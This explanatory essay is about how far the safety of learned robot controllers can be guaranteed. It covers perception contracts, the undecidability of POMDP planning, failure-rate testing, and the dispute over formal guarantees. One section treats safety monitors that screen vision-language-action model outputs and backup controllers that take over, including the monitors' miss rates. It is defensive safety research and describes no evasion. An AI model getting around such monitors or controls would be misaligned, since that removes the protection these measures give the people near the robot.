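A perception contract specifies how far the vision system's estimates may be from the truth. The engineer proves that the robot is safe as long as the estimates stay within those limits, so the proof doesn't have to describe images. Suppose the contract requires the estimated distance to a wall to always be within 10% of the true distance, and the robot stops at once when its estimate falls to 0.5 m. At a true distance of 0.45 m, the estimate can be at most 0.495 m, so the robot must already have stopped.

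Someone still has to show that the vision system keeps to the contract, and for this Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, rely on samples. If a share p̂ of n sampled estimates falls within the limits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 15,000 samples and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.01, so if 99.5% of the samples are within the limits, the true share is at least 98.5%. If the true share is 98.5% and errors are independent, a run of 100 frames has a 78% chance of including at least one bad estimate. One bad estimate needn't cause a collision, but the safety proof assumes there are none, so it would not apply to most runs.

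Li, Yang and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft landing from 2,300 m away and a drone flying through a series of gates. They describe the vision systems as far beyond what verification tools can handle. Their algorithm narrows the range of lighting and other conditions until it can prove the requirement or finds a case that violates it, and it identified a low sun as one possible cause of failure. A list of such conditions would also be useful for home robots. For example, a developer could promise safe movement only when the lights are on and have the robot stay put in the dark.

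In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the robot also uses the contract while it moves. The system calculates which true states are compatible with the current estimate and acts on the riskiest. With an estimate of 0.5 m and a 10% error, it would behave as if the wall were about 0.45 m away. The evidence that the vision system satisfies the contract still comes from data rather than proof.

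### What no algorithm can decide

Some limits would remain even if the camera problem were solved. In a POMDP, the robot chooses actions without knowing the true state. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that it is undecidable whether some plan, of any length, reaches the goal with a probability above a threshold such as 90%. This means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every POMDP, however much time it has. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that this is true even in the simplest case, where the robot observes nothing.

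In that case, a plan is just a list of actions. A computer can test all lists of one action, then all lists of two, and so on, and will eventually find a good plan if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and there is no general way to tell that no good plan exists.

A time limit removes this obstacle, because there are then only finitely many plans. With A actions, O possible observations and H steps, a complete plan has to name an action for every sequence of observations, so the number of plans is

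A^((O^H − 1) / (O − 1))

With three actions and two observations, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ plans for five steps and about 10⁴⁸⁸ for ten. The problem is now solvable in principle, but there are far too many plans to list, and large problems are difficult even for more efficient methods.

Limiting the robot's memory also helps. One version of the question is whether the robot can reach its goal with a probability as close to 1 as we like. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that this version is NP-complete for controllers with a small memory, as is verifying ReLU networks. It can be hard to answer, but an algorithm can always do it.

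The undecidability result applies only to the search for a plan across all possible POMDPs. If a developer has a finite model of the house and a controller with limited memory, a computer can calculate how likely that controller is to reach the bathroom. For a household robot with a step limit, the amount of computation and the lack of a model of the house are much more serious obstacles than undecidability.

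### Monitors and backup controllers

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and directly output movements. These models often have billions of parameters, far more than the methods above can handle. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes their behaviour as unpredictable and surveys ways to make them safer. SafeVLA, for example, assigns a penalty to dangerous actions and trains the model to complete its task while keeping the total penalty below a limit. This can make accidents rarer, but meeting the limit in training doesn't prove that the model will meet it in a new kitchen.

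Developers can also check actions before the robot carries them out. *Pre-VLA* (2026) describes a monitor that screens short sequences of proposed actions, using the internal signals of a model that has processed the robot's images, instruction and planned movements together. If the monitor rejects a sequence, the system can generate another, up to a retry limit.

Because such a monitor is a trained network, it makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of proposed sequences are unsafe, and the monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly rejecting 5% of the safe ones. Then only about 0.55% of the accepted sequences are unsafe, a ninefold improvement. But if a trip takes 200 accepted sequences and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 67%.

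A simpler monitor, combined with a simple backup controller, allows an actual proof. The learned controller drives as long as the backup could still stop the robot in time. Let v be the robot's speed, a its braking deceleration, Δ the time between checks, d the measured distance to the nearest obstacle and ε the largest measurement error. The learned controller stays in charge only if

d − ε > vΔ + v² / (2a)

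At 0.5 m/s, with a deceleration of 1 m/s², ten checks per second and an error of up to 5 cm, the backup takes over at a measured distance of 22.5 cm. The engineer only has to prove that this rule and the brakes work, whatever the learned controller does. If a larger model replaces the learned controller, the proof still holds, provided the rule also limits how much the new model can speed up between checks.

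The proof holds only if the distance sensor's error is at most ε, and some sensors miss glass doors or thin cables. The rule also assumes that obstacles don't move towards the robot and that stopping is safe, but stopping in a doorway during a fire may not be. The proof guarantees only that the robot won't drive into something, so a robot that stops at the first chair and never reaches the bathroom still meets the guarantee.

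### Zero failures in 300 trials

When nobody can prove that the whole system is safe, a developer can test it many times and calculate how high the failure rate might still be. If the robot fails with probability p on each trip, the chance of n independent trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trips without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in those 300 trips would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The developer would need about 30,000 trips without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

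Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the robot moves and what happens when it fails. At ten trips a day, it would fail once every ten days on average. This may be acceptable if failing means getting stuck behind a sofa, but not if it means knocking someone over, so a developer should count the two kinds of failure separately.

The calculation is also valid only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose the 300 trips took place in ten homes, 30 in each, and the robot fails whenever a home has a glass door. Repeated trips within a home then add almost no information, so the developer effectively has ten trials. Ten successes only show that fewer than about 26% of homes would cause a failure. The developer also has to start counting again after changing the controller, the camera or the speed limit.

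Testing has one major advantage over the proofs above: it uses the real camera. The robot drives into real bathrooms and photographs them, so nobody has to describe the images a bathroom can produce. But the result, like the conformal guarantee on answers, is a rate over many cases, so the next trip could still fail.

### The dispute over guarantees

Researchers disagree about whether formal guarantees are a realistic goal for AI in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that they are, and that research could plausibly make them practical without making the systems uncompetitive. The paper also argues that, above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. It reasons that society already holds safety-critical systems to high standards, and that AI systems should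 face standards at least as strict because they may soon be at least as critical.

The main objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical model rather than to the real house. Someone has to describe the house, the people in it and what counts as harm, and this description will always be incomplete. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important, such as a toddler who crawls under the robot. Then even a flawless proof limits the chance of an accident only to 5%, and the remaining risk can be reduced only by improving or testing the model. On this view, a certificate could do harm if owners assume it covers the real house.

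In the grey-image braking test, the newer method settled every cell, including the nearly 39% that had been undecided. But this took over 1,000 GPU-hours for a car with only two state variables and 32 × 32 images, and the guarantee still depends on a generator that nobody has formally linked to a real camera.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for high confidence rather than certainty, so imperfect models don't by themselves defeat their case. The disagreement is more about whether anyone can test a model of the physical world well enough to justify that confidence. This seems achievable for a narrow claim such as "the robot stops before it touches a stationary obstacle", where an engineer can measure the braking distance and the sensor error. It seems much less likely for "the robot will do no harm in any home", because nobody can list everything that could go wrong in a home.

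Verification with an imperfect model is more dependable for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the verifier finds a situation in which the simulated robot hits a wall, an engineer can recreate it with the real robot and see whether that robot hits the wall too. A result of no faults can't be checked this way, because the generator may be unable to produce the images that would cause a failure.
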